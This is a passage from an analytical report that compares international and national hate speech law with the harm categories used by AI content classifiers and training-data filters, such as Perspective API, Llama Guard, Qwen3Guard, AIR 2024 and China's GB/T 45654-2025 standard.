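| Intent | Did the speaker mean to turn the audience against the group? Carelessness is not enough. | The speaker |
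| Content and form | How direct and provocative are the words, and what kind of argument do they make? | The words |
| Extent | How public and how frequent was the speech, how many people did it reach, and could they act on it? | The audience |
| Likelihood | Was there a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group? | The audience and the moment |

A court can judge only content and form from the words alone, which is a problem for a filter that receives nothing else. Intent matters particularly for copied text. The plan notes that article 20 refers to advocacy and incitement rather than the "mere distribution or circulation of material", so an archivist is not guilty of incitement merely for putting a racist pamphlet online.

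South African judges have reached opposite conclusions about the same words. "Kill the Boer" is a line from an anti-apartheid song, and "Boer" can mean a farmer or a white Afrikaner. The politician Julius Malema sang it at rallies. In 2011 an Equality Court judge ruled that this was hate speech. In 2022 another judge ruled that it was not, and an appeal court agreed in 2024, holding that a reasonable listener would take the song as a historical protest and a political performance. The Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal in March 2025. A court would probably rule differently if a stranger chanted the line outside a farmhouse at night.

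### Ideas of racial superiority

The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965) goes further than the ICCPR. Article 4 requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred". Taken literally, this covers a calm pseudo-scientific essay that ranks races by intelligence and calls for no action, as well as a reprint of a nineteenth-century book on the subject.

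The drafting history explains why the article is so broad. When states negotiated the convention, many feared that authoritarian ideologies would return, according to *General Recommendation 15* (1993) by CERD, the committee that monitors the convention. CERD wrote that, given this fear, the drafters were right to regard a ban on spreading ideas of racial superiority as crucial.

CERD has since read the article more narrowly. Its *General recommendation No. 35*, adopted in 2013, advises states to reserve criminal law for serious cases, deal with the rest by other means, and criminalise insults and ridicule only when they clearly amount to incitement. It advises courts to consider the content of the speech, the political climate, the speaker's position, the reach and purpose of the message, intent, and the likelihood of harm. These factors are nearly the same as those in the Rabat plan. A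 UN special rapporteur on free expression, quoted in the Carter Center's database of election standards, similarly urged governments to resist criminalising hateful speech "except in the gravest situations".

The treaty's wording has not changed, however, and a government that wants a broad ban can still rely on it. Australia, Japan and the United States limited their acceptance of article 4 because of its effect on free speech.

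### Dignity and group insult

German law treats some speech as harmful even when no one is likely to act on it. Section 130 of the criminal code sets a penalty of three months to five years in prison for inciting hatred against a group, or for attacking human dignity by insulting or maliciously defaming one, if the speech is capable of disturbing the public peace. The same section forbids denying the Holocaust. That ban is hard to reconcile with General Comment 34, under which states should not punish opinions about historical facts, although in 1996 the Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson.

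Even this broad law permits most hostile speech. Jaki and De Smedt (2018), in *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter*, collected more than 50,000 tweets from over 100 accounts around the time of Germany's 2017 election. They chose accounts that used racial slurs and violent language, yet they found relatively few clearly illegal messages. Their examples of possible offences include a call to find a man and castrate him on the spot, which is plainly incitement to a crime, and a warning that Germans must defend themselves or soon be foreigners, which resembles things that politicians say. They then adopted a working definition of hate speech that was much wider than German law and included legal but offensive tweets.

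Canada forbids the wilful promotion of hatred. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990) the Supreme Court upheld this offence by four votes to three. James Keegstra, a schoolteacher in Alberta, had taught his pupils that Jews were treacherous and had invented the Holocaust. The majority identified two harms, the humiliation of the people attacked and the gradual persuasion of everyone else.

The court later made clear that insult alone is not enough. *Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned flyers against gay people. The provincial human rights law at issue forbade material that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" a protected group. The judges struck out those words and kept only the ban on exposing a group to hatred, meaning detestation and vilification. They found that two of the four flyers broke that ban.

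Canada's parliament changed the offence by passing the Combatting Hate Act, or Bill C-9, on 17 June 2026 (Amundson, 2026, *Parliament passes Bill C-9 into law*). The act, which took effect that summer, removes a defence for people who express an opinion in good faith on a religious subject or from belief in a religious text. *Canadian Senate passes bill removing religious defence from hate speech law* (Colsy, 2026) reports that Catholic bishops feared prosecutions of clergy for teaching church doctrine. The government replied that the law still covers only the wilful promotion of hatred and does not ban reading the Bible. The act also adds symbols such as the noose to the list of prohibited hate displays. The effect on sermons may be smaller than either side suggests, because the threshold for hatred was already high and the old defence was weak. In 2001 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the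 conviction of a pastor, Mark Harding, who had relied on that defence after distributing pamphlets against Muslims.

Australia has moved in the same direction, but more hesitantly. Its federal law has long made it a civil wrong to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" people in public because of their race. In February 2025 parliament made it a crime to threaten violence against groups, including those defined by sexual orientation, gender identity or disability, and made it easier to convict people who urge such violence. In December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach. The government then proposed a new crime of promoting racial hatred. The proposal included an exemption for quoting religious texts in teaching, similar to one that another government was removing within the same six months. The Australian government dropped the proposal in January 2026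 because it lacked the votes, and parliament instead passed powers to ban hate groups and heavier penalties for religious leaders who advocate violence.

### Religious offence

Laws against religious offence protect beliefs and the feelings of believers. Section 299 of India's penal code, which replaced an almost identical colonial provision in 2024, punishes deliberate and malicious insults to a religion with up to three years in prison. Prosecutors need not show that anyone was in danger. The Supreme Court upheld the earlier provision in 1957, reasoning that such insults tend to cause disorder. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad carries the death penalty. The Pew Research Center counted 79 countries and territories with blasphemy laws in 2019.

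The UN bodies oppose blasphemy laws. General Comment 34 holds them incompatible with the ICCPR unless the speech also meets the test in article 20. OHCHR says the law should protect Muslims or Hindus from hostility and violence but leave their religions open to criticism and ridicule. The Rabat plan adds that governments often use blasphemy laws against religious minorities, dissenters and atheists. In practice, it can be hard to separate attacks on believers from criticism of their religion. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a fine on a woman who had suggested in a seminar that Muhammad was a paedophile, accepting Austria's aim of keeping religious peace.

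Courts in Britain and America have been firmer. In October 2025 a London court overturned the conviction of Hamit Coskun, who had burned a Koran outside the Turkish consulate, and the judge noted that English law has no offence of blasphemy. Justice William Douglas raised a similar case in his separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, which FindLaw reproduces. He asked whether a man who tears up his own Bible to celebrate becoming an atheist may be indicted, and he plainly thought the man could not be.

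### Public morals and the unity of the state

The broadest restrictions protect a society's morals or the state itself. In 2013 Russia banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" directed at children, and in December 2022 it extended the ban to audiences of any age. In November 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, which made taking part in it punishable by prison, although no organisation of that name exists. A law in force since September 2025 extends the restrictions to readers by fining people who deliberately search online for texts on the government's list of extremist material.

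The Human Rights Committee considered an early version of Russia's propaganda ban in *Fedotova v. Russia* (2012). Irina Fedotova had displayed posters near a school in Ryazan declaring that homosexuality was normal, and a court fined her under a regional law. Russia argued that it was protecting children's morals. The committee found that Russia had violated her freedom of expression, because it had given no good reason to restrict statements about gay relationships but allow the same statements about heterosexual ones. The committee also holds that restrictions meant to protect morals must not be based on a single tradition alone.

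In China, inciting people to split the country can bring five years in prison, and more for ringleaders. The internet regulator's 2020 content rules also prohibit material that undermines national unity, harms the nation's honour and interests, or distorts the deeds of its heroes and martyrs. A second list covers "undesirable" material that platforms are to guard against, such as sensational headlines and sexual innuendo. The rules cover ethnic hatred, but they most often protect the state's interests. A history of a famine or an uprising could violate them without attacking any group of people.

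General Comment 34 rejects much of this. It says governments may not use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest, and must define offences such as "extremist activity" clearly. Russia is bound by the ICCPR and has kept its laws anyway, while China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

### Five texts under seven sets of rules

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to five short texts if an adult published each one online, without a threat or a call for violence. A court would also look at the circumstances.

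| Legal system | Claim that a caste is unclean | Mockery of a prophet | Court judgment quoting a genocidal slogan | Leaflet defending same-sex love | Call for a region's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Canada | Disputed: the law does not name caste, and the hatred must be extreme | Protected, unless it promotes hatred of believers | Protected | Protected | Protected |
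| Germany | Disputed: it must attack dignity and be able to disturb the peace | Disputed: a crime only if it could disturb the peace | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| India | Unlawful | Unlawful if deliberate and malicious | Protected | Protected | Disputed: statutes forbid it, but courts look at its effect |
| Russia | Probably unlawful, as an insult based on origin | Unlawful if meant to insult believers | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
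| China | Disputed: the law names ethnic hatred but not caste | Disputed: it may count as an insult to an ethnic minority | Lawful | Disputed: no statute forbids it, but censors often remove such material | Unlawful |
| UN treaties | Disputed: CERD includes caste under "descent", and India disagrees | Protected, unless it incites hatred of believers | Protected | Protected | Protected |

India disputes CERD's reading of "descent", yet its own law on caste is stricter than any other country's. The Protection of Civil Rights Act of 1955 makes it a crime to encourage the practice of untouchability, including by justifying it on historical, philosophical or religious grounds. Another statute punishes publicly humiliating members of the castes once called untouchable. In the other countries, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that a caste is an ethnic group or something similar.

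A relevant case for the Indian entry on independence is *Balwant Singh v. State of Punjab* (1995), in which the Supreme Court acquitted two men who had shouted slogans for a separate Sikh state outside a cinema, hours after Indira Gandhi's assassination. The judges saw no threat to the state in a few slogans that drew no response from the crowd. India's newer law against endangering national unity allows a life sentence and is worded so broadly that a speaker today can't be sure of acquittal.

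All seven allow the judgment, although it contains the most dangerous words of the five. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime under international law, as UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* sets out. When the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted three media figures in 2003, its judges quoted the broadcasts and articles that had called for the killing of Tutsi to explain why they were criminal. The law permits the quotation because its purpose differs from that of the original. Journalists have had to go to court for the same treatment. Denmark convicted the reporter Jens Olaf Jersild for broadcasting an interview with young racists, and in 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his freedom of expression because the purpose of his programme was to expose them.

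### Should the law restrict hate speech?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts laws against inciting imminent violence. They disagree about speech that degrades a group without putting anyone in immediate danger. Germany and Canada sometimes punish such speech, while the United States does not.

Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known defence of hate speech laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He argues that they protect dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. People need some assurance that they can go to work or walk down the street with their children without being treated as outcasts. A poster calling Muslims terrorists undermines that assurance and shows other bigots that they are not alone. One poster may do little damage, but Waldron compares the effect to pollution, which builds up from many small sources. He worries most about printed and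 posted material because it stays in view. His argument does not support blasphemy laws, because a joke about Muhammad leaves Muslims' civic standing intact.

Critics reply that nobody has shown that these laws work. Even if minorities felt safer in Germany than in the United States, it would be hard to show that speech law was the reason, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. The American legal scholar Edwin Baker also objected that speech usually does harm only by persuading listeners, who remain responsible for what they do next. Waldron answers that the hateful display is itself part of the harm, because people judge their standing by what they see around them. This answer is convincing for a sign on a shop door, but less so for a page on an obscure website that members of the group never see.

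The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the main principled argument against restriction, most directly in his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009). He argued that a majority may force its opponents to obey a law against discrimination because they had a fair chance to argue against it. If the majority bans them from expressing their views, it loses part of its right to make them obey. Hate speech laws would then weaken the justification for enforcing the discrimination laws that their supporters care about.

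Waldron replies that legitimacy is a matter of degree. A racist in Britain can still campaign against the Equality Act in moderate language, and it would be strange if a ban on the most vicious leaflets released him from the duty not to discriminate. This reply works well for opinions that have a moderate version, but badly for the claim that a caste is unclean, which is degrading however politely it is put. Banning that claim means banning the opinion itself, and supporters of the ban have to defend that.

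Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, adds the practical objection in *HATE* (2018) that governments turn these laws against minorities and critics. The Black activist Michael X, imprisoned in 1967, was among the first people jailed by British courts for inciting racial hatred. Bodies that favour restriction report the same problem. CERD observes that states have used vague speech laws to the detriment of the groups the convention protects. The Rabat plan describes a pervasive pattern in which authorities leave real incitement unpunished while persecuting minorities under incitement laws.

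Supporters answer that precise laws and independent courts can prevent most of this abuse. Canada gives them some support, since its judges narrowed the Saskatchewan law when it reached too far. Strossen prefers counterspeech, which means answering hateful speech with better arguments. That is a lot to expect of the people under attack, who may be too few or too frightened to reply. But her objection is hard to answer where courts are weak, because a government there can use a law against hatred much as Russia uses its law against extremism.

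## Toxicity and safety categories written by companies and researchers

Most filter builders borrow a definition of harm written for another purpose, such as filtering search suggestions or moderating comments under news articles. Few start from the laws on hate speech.

### Two word lists

The C4 blocklist is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the company uses to screen its autocomplete and recommendations. Staff picked the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the choice subjective and invite anyone to add words to the 28 language lists.

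An overcautious list does little damage in a search box, because a customer who gets no suggestion for an anatomical term can still type it in full. When Google applied the same list to C4, it removed text containing the term from the collection. The list includes racial slurs but doesn't name protected groups or define hate, so an essay arguing for racial superiority would pass if it used none of the listed words.

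Hatebase, a multilingual database of slurs, had a purpose much closer to that of incitement law. It began in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. The partners treated hate speech as a possible early warning of violence, and the data informed the Sentinel Project's work in Kenya, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to Hatebase's *The Platform*, the vocabulary covers nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class. None of the national speech laws compared earlier mentions class.

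Milenio Stadium's *Who determines what's hate?* quotes a definition with a far lower threshold than any court's. It covers any term that "broadly categorizes a specific group of people" by malignant or merely subjective attributes. Human graders rated the terms from mildly offensive ("bimbo") to extremely offensive. In the same article, Cara Zwibel, a Canadian civil liberties lawyer, objected that somebody has to examine the context before deciding whether to remove something.

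Some data support her objection. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing Hatebase terms and had people label about 25,000 of them. A majority of labellers called only 5% of the tweets hate speech. Davidson's team then shortened the list of terms, and Stranisci and Hardmeier used the shorter version when they tested word lists as pretraining filters. Hatebase closed in 2022 and is now an archive, so anyone who filters with it today is using an old list of insults.

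### Toxicity

The most influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that launched the Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw had people label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and later released a much larger set from Civil Comments, a commenting tool for news sites. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Google's Gopher and Gemini among the models whose developers used it in training.

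Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the examples had looser instructions and could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that everybody in the thread enjoyed could therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the published definition.

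The idea that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. A more basic problem for pretraining is that most web pages, such as those containing a nineteenth-century novel or a court record, are not part of a discussion that anyone could leave.

Perspective also returns scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Only the last concerns protected categories, and Jigsaw defines it in one sentence without listing the groups. Researchers usually use only the general toxicity score, which does not measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. That score also covers only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. A filter that submits a whole web page may get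 a score for only its opening paragraph.

Jigsaw also changed what its model counts as toxic by retraining it from time to time, and it did not announce every update. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test sentences, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text and the definition of toxicity had stayed the same.

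Luo and colleagues found that few of the toxic comments they tested were hate speech. They asked law students to judge 418 Civil Comments posts with toxicity values above 0.5 against the eleven definitions the researchers had drawn from Canadian law and platform rules. Only ten posts (2.4%) fit any of the definitions, and another 17 were unclear. The sample is small and the judges were students, but the gap is too large for either to explain. A filter that removes toxic comments in order to remove hate speech will mostly remove comments that are rude but not hate speech.

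Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can continue to study it. Its definition of toxicity will remain in use after the shutdown because other classifiers, including Dolma's toxicity filter and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, were trained on Jigsaw's labels.

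### Safety categories for chatbots

Once chatbots became popular, companies needed definitions that covered dangerous help as well as abuse. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known result. The first version, released in December 2023, had six categories. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, has fourteen:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones
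- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- sexual content
- defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- specialised advice, for example on medicine or law
- elections
- abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs.

Meta's usage policy covers much of the same ground, but the first thirteen categories follow a hazard list by MLCommons, an industry non-profit. MLCommons drew up the list in a working group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, and uses it to grade chatbots in a benchmark called AILuminate. The benchmark's first full version has twelve hazards because MLCommons dropped elections.

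Several of these categories make sense only for a chatbot. A company may not want its product to prescribe drugs, since it could be sued for bad advice, but a model needs medical textbooks to understand medicine. A developer who used the whole list as a pretraining filter would delete much of the professional literature. Hate is one of the fourteen categories, so the filter would mostly target material that hate speech law doesn't cover.

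Academic lists are often longer. SALAD-Bench, which Lijun Li and colleagues published in 2024, sorts about 21,000 test questions into six broad domains, sixteen tasks and 66 categories. Its domains include misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm, and it puts hateful content and unfair representation of groups under one heading. The extra detail is useful for finding weak spots in a model, but the categories mainly distinguish kinds of harm, so they don't settle which groups count.

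### Qwen3Guard and political speech

Alibaba's guardrail has nine categories, each defined in a sentence or two in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Hate speech falls under "unethical acts", along with bias, insults, defamation, extremism and anything else immoral. The definition doesn't list protected groups. The labels came mostly from votes among Alibaba's own language models, checked against a small set labelled by people, so in practice those votes determined which groups were protected.

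The "politically sensitive topics" category covers only deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that risk deceiving the public or causing social harm. Read literally, this definition would not cover an accurate history of a famine or a call for a region's independence, though both could break Chinese law.

Qwen3Guard seems to follow the category's name more than its definition. *TWGuard* (2026), a study that adapted a guardrail to Taiwanese usage, examined 21 harmless texts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in its strict mode. Eighteen involved politics, and many were ordinary talk about public figures. The sample is small, and the researchers themselves judged such talk legitimate, but the written definition gives no reason to expect these errors.

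The Qwen3Guard team assigned the middle label, "controversial", by training a strict and a lenient version of the model on part of the data and marking the texts in the rest on which the two versions disagreed. The label therefore identifies texts near the model's own borderline, whether or not countries with different legal systems, or different groups of people, disagree about them.

An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of harmful texts a program catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually harmful, and a perfect score is 100. On OpenAI's moderation data, the largest version of the program had an F1 score of 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On Aegis, a dataset from Nvidia, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The builders of the two datasets evidently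 used different thresholds for harm, so neither mode scored higher on both.

### The groups in these definitions

| Definition | Original purpose | Groups named |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | Search suggestions | None |
| Hatebase | Early warning of violence | Nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, class |
| Perspective API | Comment moderation | None; one score covers attacks on "identity" |
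| Llama Guard, first version | Chatbot safety | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, disability, given as examples |
| Qwen3Guard | Chatbot safety | None |

The law most similar to Llama Guard's list is Canada's criminal law on hate speech, which protects almost the same groups and adds age. Both cover far more groups than the EU's minimum standard for criminal law. Meta's list is open-ended because it gives the groups only as examples, whereas Canada's is fixed. Llama Guard 3 uses the phrase "sensitive, personal characteristics" for the same idea.

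The definitions that don't list groups leave whoever labels the examples to decide which groups are covered. A missing list would be a serious defect in a country's law, but it tends to go unnoticed in a filter.

Some newer guardrails have no fixed definition of harm. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, which labels text under whatever policy the operator gives it. That policy could be the Canadian Criminal Code or the Rabat factors. Hartmann and colleagues rightly point out that with such tools, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harm, and that people keep no better records of their prompts than Jigsaw did of its model updates.

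### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of company and government lists. Its researchers read eight government policies line by line: the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. They did the same for nine companies' sixteen policies, which they grouped into thirteen sets. They found 314 risk categories in total, and did not use language models because those might invent entries.

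The 314 categories form the lowest level of a four-level hierarchy, beneath four top headings, 16 groups and 45 narrower groups. Of these categories, 38 concern systems and operations, 79 content safety, 52 society, and 145 law and rights. The law and rights count is inflated because the researchers paired each kind of discrimination with each protected characteristic, and each kind of privacy violation with each type of data. These pairings produced 132 of the 145 categories.

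They found twenty protected characteristics: race, ethnicity, colour, gender, sexual orientation, religion, beliefs, nationality, geographic region, caste, social behaviours, physical characteristics, mental characteristics, predicted personality, health conditions, disability, pregnancy, genetic information, occupation and age. Some, such as pregnancy and genetic information, appear in employment law but not in speech law. Predicted personality appears in neither and reflects a worry about computer profiling. The list omits language and social class, which are both common in constitutions.

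No company named all twenty, although some came close. Google named none and referred instead to "sensitive or protected characteristics", so readers can't tell which law it meant.

All thirteen sets of company policies prohibited harassment, privacy violations, misuse of sensitive data and other crimes. All but one prohibited child sexual abuse material, celebrating suffering and selling sexual content. The policies had less in common in their details. The researchers split harassment into eleven forms, such as bullying, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and trolling, and no company listed more than six.

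The details of companies' rules often reflect their home countries. Mistral, a French company, prohibited denying atrocities such as the Holocaust, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France. DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, prohibited glorifying wars of aggression. They were also the only companies to prohibit disrupting social order, a category that includes "subverting state power". The researchers describe the Chinese government's pressure to prohibit this as censorship. Only OpenAI prohibited discouraging people from voting.

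**Where governments agree.** The study's text gives seven risk categories as common to the EU, the United States and China, but then lists ten:

- automated decisions
- unsafe autonomous systems
- advice in regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other crimes.

On either count, the shared list contains discrimination but not hate speech, violence or sexual content. The three governments had reached some agreement on how organisations may use AI, but none on what content it may produce. The list therefore offers very little to a developer looking for an international standard for a harm filter.

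The EU documents covered 23 of the 45 narrower groups, but the AI Act set binding requirements for only seven. One particular focus was AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation. Only the American order mentioned harm to workers, such as surveillance and worse job quality. The Chinese rules also covered 23 groups, usually in more detail, and added damage to a person's honour and the power to mobilise public opinion.

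Taken together, the companies prohibited more than the governments did, except on harm to workers, which no company mentioned. The researchers conclude that governments could demand more without burdening some of the companies. That may be too optimistic, because a company can change its own rules at any time and decide how strictly to enforce them. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90% of the risks in China's 2023 rules for generative AI.

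These policies cover what customers may do with a model, not what the company removes from its training data. A company may well train on text that it forbids its users to produce.

The study also reflects the documents as they stood in mid-2024, before the AI Act entered into force that August. President Trump revoked the Biden order, the only one of the 24 documents that covered harm to workers, on his first day back in office in January 2025. OpenAI has since rewritten its usage policy. The researchers left out Alibaba because its policy was too general to analyse, but Qwen3Guard's definitions have partly filled that gap.

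### Setting laws, platforms and datasets side by side

Luo and colleagues checked material that researchers had already labelled as hateful against enforceable rules. All eleven definitions they used protected six characteristics: race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex or gender, sexual orientation, and disability. Every Canadian law they used also protected age, but Meta, Reddit and TikTok left it out. Only the Northwest Territories protected political belief.

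The law students' verdicts often differed from the original labels. In a sample of 20 posts from a dataset of implicit hate, the original labellers had marked nine as hateful, but the students found that none fell under any of the eleven definitions. The writer of one post asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". The students thought this argued for discrimination without insulting or dehumanising anybody. In a sample of 20 posts from HateXplain, a dataset with many posts from the far-right platform Gab, eight were labelled hateful and the students found ten violations. Researchers' labels therefore measure different things from one dataset to the next and are not consistently stricter than the law.

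*HATEPRISM*, by Rizwan and colleagues, is broader but less detailed. It covers 14 countries, 14 platforms and 38 papers presenting hate speech datasets in 20 languages. Only 43% of the countries had rules that specifically defined online hate speech. Four of the platforms (Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok and Gab) had no strict definition of hate speech.

The TikTok entry is odd because Luo and colleagues used a TikTok policy from December 2022 that protected nine groups. TikTok may have changed its policy, or the two teams may have counted different things as a definition. Such comparisons depend on the date and on judgements about wording.

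The datasets were the weakest part. A third of the papers gave no clear definition of hate speech, and only three compared their work with the rules of the platform that supplied the posts. Their labels ranged from racism and homophobia to irony and body shaming. More than half of the studies used posts from X, although Facebook has about five times as many users. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat conversation on X as ordinary, often from labels with no written criteria.

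### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and lift restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. At the same time, it changed its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed them the "hateful conduct" policy.

Meta's new text permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", and gives political and religious debate as the reason. Users may also argue that women should be kept out of military, police or teaching jobs. Meta also deleted rules against comparing women to household objects or property and against calling transgender people "it".

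Meta changed how protected groups could be treated but kept the same list of protected characteristics: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. Comparing only the groups, as many studies of hate speech definitions do, would not show this change.

Supporters could reasonably say that the old rules banned opinions that are legal in most democracies. American courts would protect every statement that Meta now permits, and most would also be legal in Canada, where the threshold for hatred is high. But the new exception is selective, because it singles out gender and sexual orientation. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel the company funds to review its moderation, criticised the changes in April 2025 as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights.

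Meta announced and published its new rules on the same day, without consulting the public, whereas Brazil's misogyny bill was still pending after three years. The new rules apply to social media posts, and Meta has not said that it changed its filters for training data. The change may still affect other developers, because researchers build datasets from content that moderators remove. Anyone who used posts that Meta deleted in 2024 as examples of hate would be training a filter on a standard that Meta has since dropped.

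## Rules that governments apply to training data directly

The Chinese state has written its own list of harms for training data as part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The European Union and the United States have no comparable list. EU law requires developers to describe how they remove illegal material, and the US government wants the models it buys to be free of ideological bias, but both leave developers to decide which text to delete.

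### The Chinese list of harms

The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), covers companies that offer the public text, images, audio or video from generative AI. It applies to pretraining data as well as to later training. Its appendix lists 31 risks. Two concern wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine, and the other 29 make up what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy information", as translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.

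| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion of the state or the overthrow of socialism; putting the country's security, interests or image at risk; encouraging separatism or damaging unity and social order; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; anything else that laws and regulations prohibit |
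| Discrimination (9) | Ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other |

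The eight named categories come from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures. Occupation is on none of the national hate speech lists compared earlier. Regional origin is rare on those lists, but insults against people from particular provinces are a familiar problem on the Chinese internet. The Chinese list does not name sexual orientation, gender identity or social class, and it omits disability unless "health" covers it. The list is open because it includes "other", so a company could count abuse of gay people there, but it could also leave that abuse out without the agreement of a court or regulator.

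Whether a statement breaks hate speech law usually depends on how extreme it is or what it is likely to cause. The Chinese list sets no such threshold for discrimination, so a mild generalisation about older workers counts just as a call to attack a minority does. Some of the political entries require incitement or promotion, but others, such as harming the nation's image, depend only on effect, so an accurate report on a food safety scandal could count.

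JD.com has not published the policy behind its classifier for "policy-prohibited data", mentioned earlier. For a company that offers AI services to the Chinese public, these 29 risks are the most likely content of such a policy.

### How a source passes or fails

The standard requires companies to check each source twice, filter everything they keep, and then test the result.

| Stage | What the company does | Limit |
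|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Checks a random sample from the source | Rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample carries a listed risk |
| After collection | Checks a random sample of what it collected from the source | The same |
| Before training | Filters all the data with keywords, classifiers or human checks | Removes illegal and unhealthy information |
| Final check by people | Reads at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% must be free of listed risks |
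| Final check by software | Scans at least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% must be free of listed risks |

Suppose a Taiwanese newspaper has 10,000 pages online. Most cover sport, food, business and local news, but 600 argue for the island's independence or report sympathetically on protests in Hong Kong. An accurate check would flag 6% of the pages, and the company would have to reject the whole site, including the 9,400 pages that weren't flagged. If only 400 of the 10,000 pages were flagged, the site would pass, and the filter would remove those 400 and keep the other 9,600.

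The 5% in the Apertus filter works differently, because that filter removes individual documents and keeps the rest of each site.

The standard also sets no sample size for checking a source, and a small sample can give the wrong result. If the company draws 100 pages at random, a site with 6% of its pages at fault has a 44% chance of passing a single check, while a site with 4% at fault has a 21% chance of failing. Larger samples would make both errors rarer but cost more.

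The result also depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. A company that treats a dataset of a million websites as one source can average the worst sites with the harmless ones, while a company that checks each domain will have to drop many domains. But if the whole dataset exceeds 5%, the first company has to give up all of it. By Mendu and colleagues' estimates, which use a different definition of harm, an ordinary web crawl would pass if the checker counted only pages that promote harm, but fail if it also counted pages that merely discuss harm.

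Companies are also expected to keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and update it every week. It must cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each ground of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so companies can choose how to allocate the other 7,500. Weekly updates suit political censorship, because a nickname for a leader or a coded reference to a protest can spread within days. They are less useful for pretraining, because adding a keyword does not remove a page's influence from a model that has already been trained.

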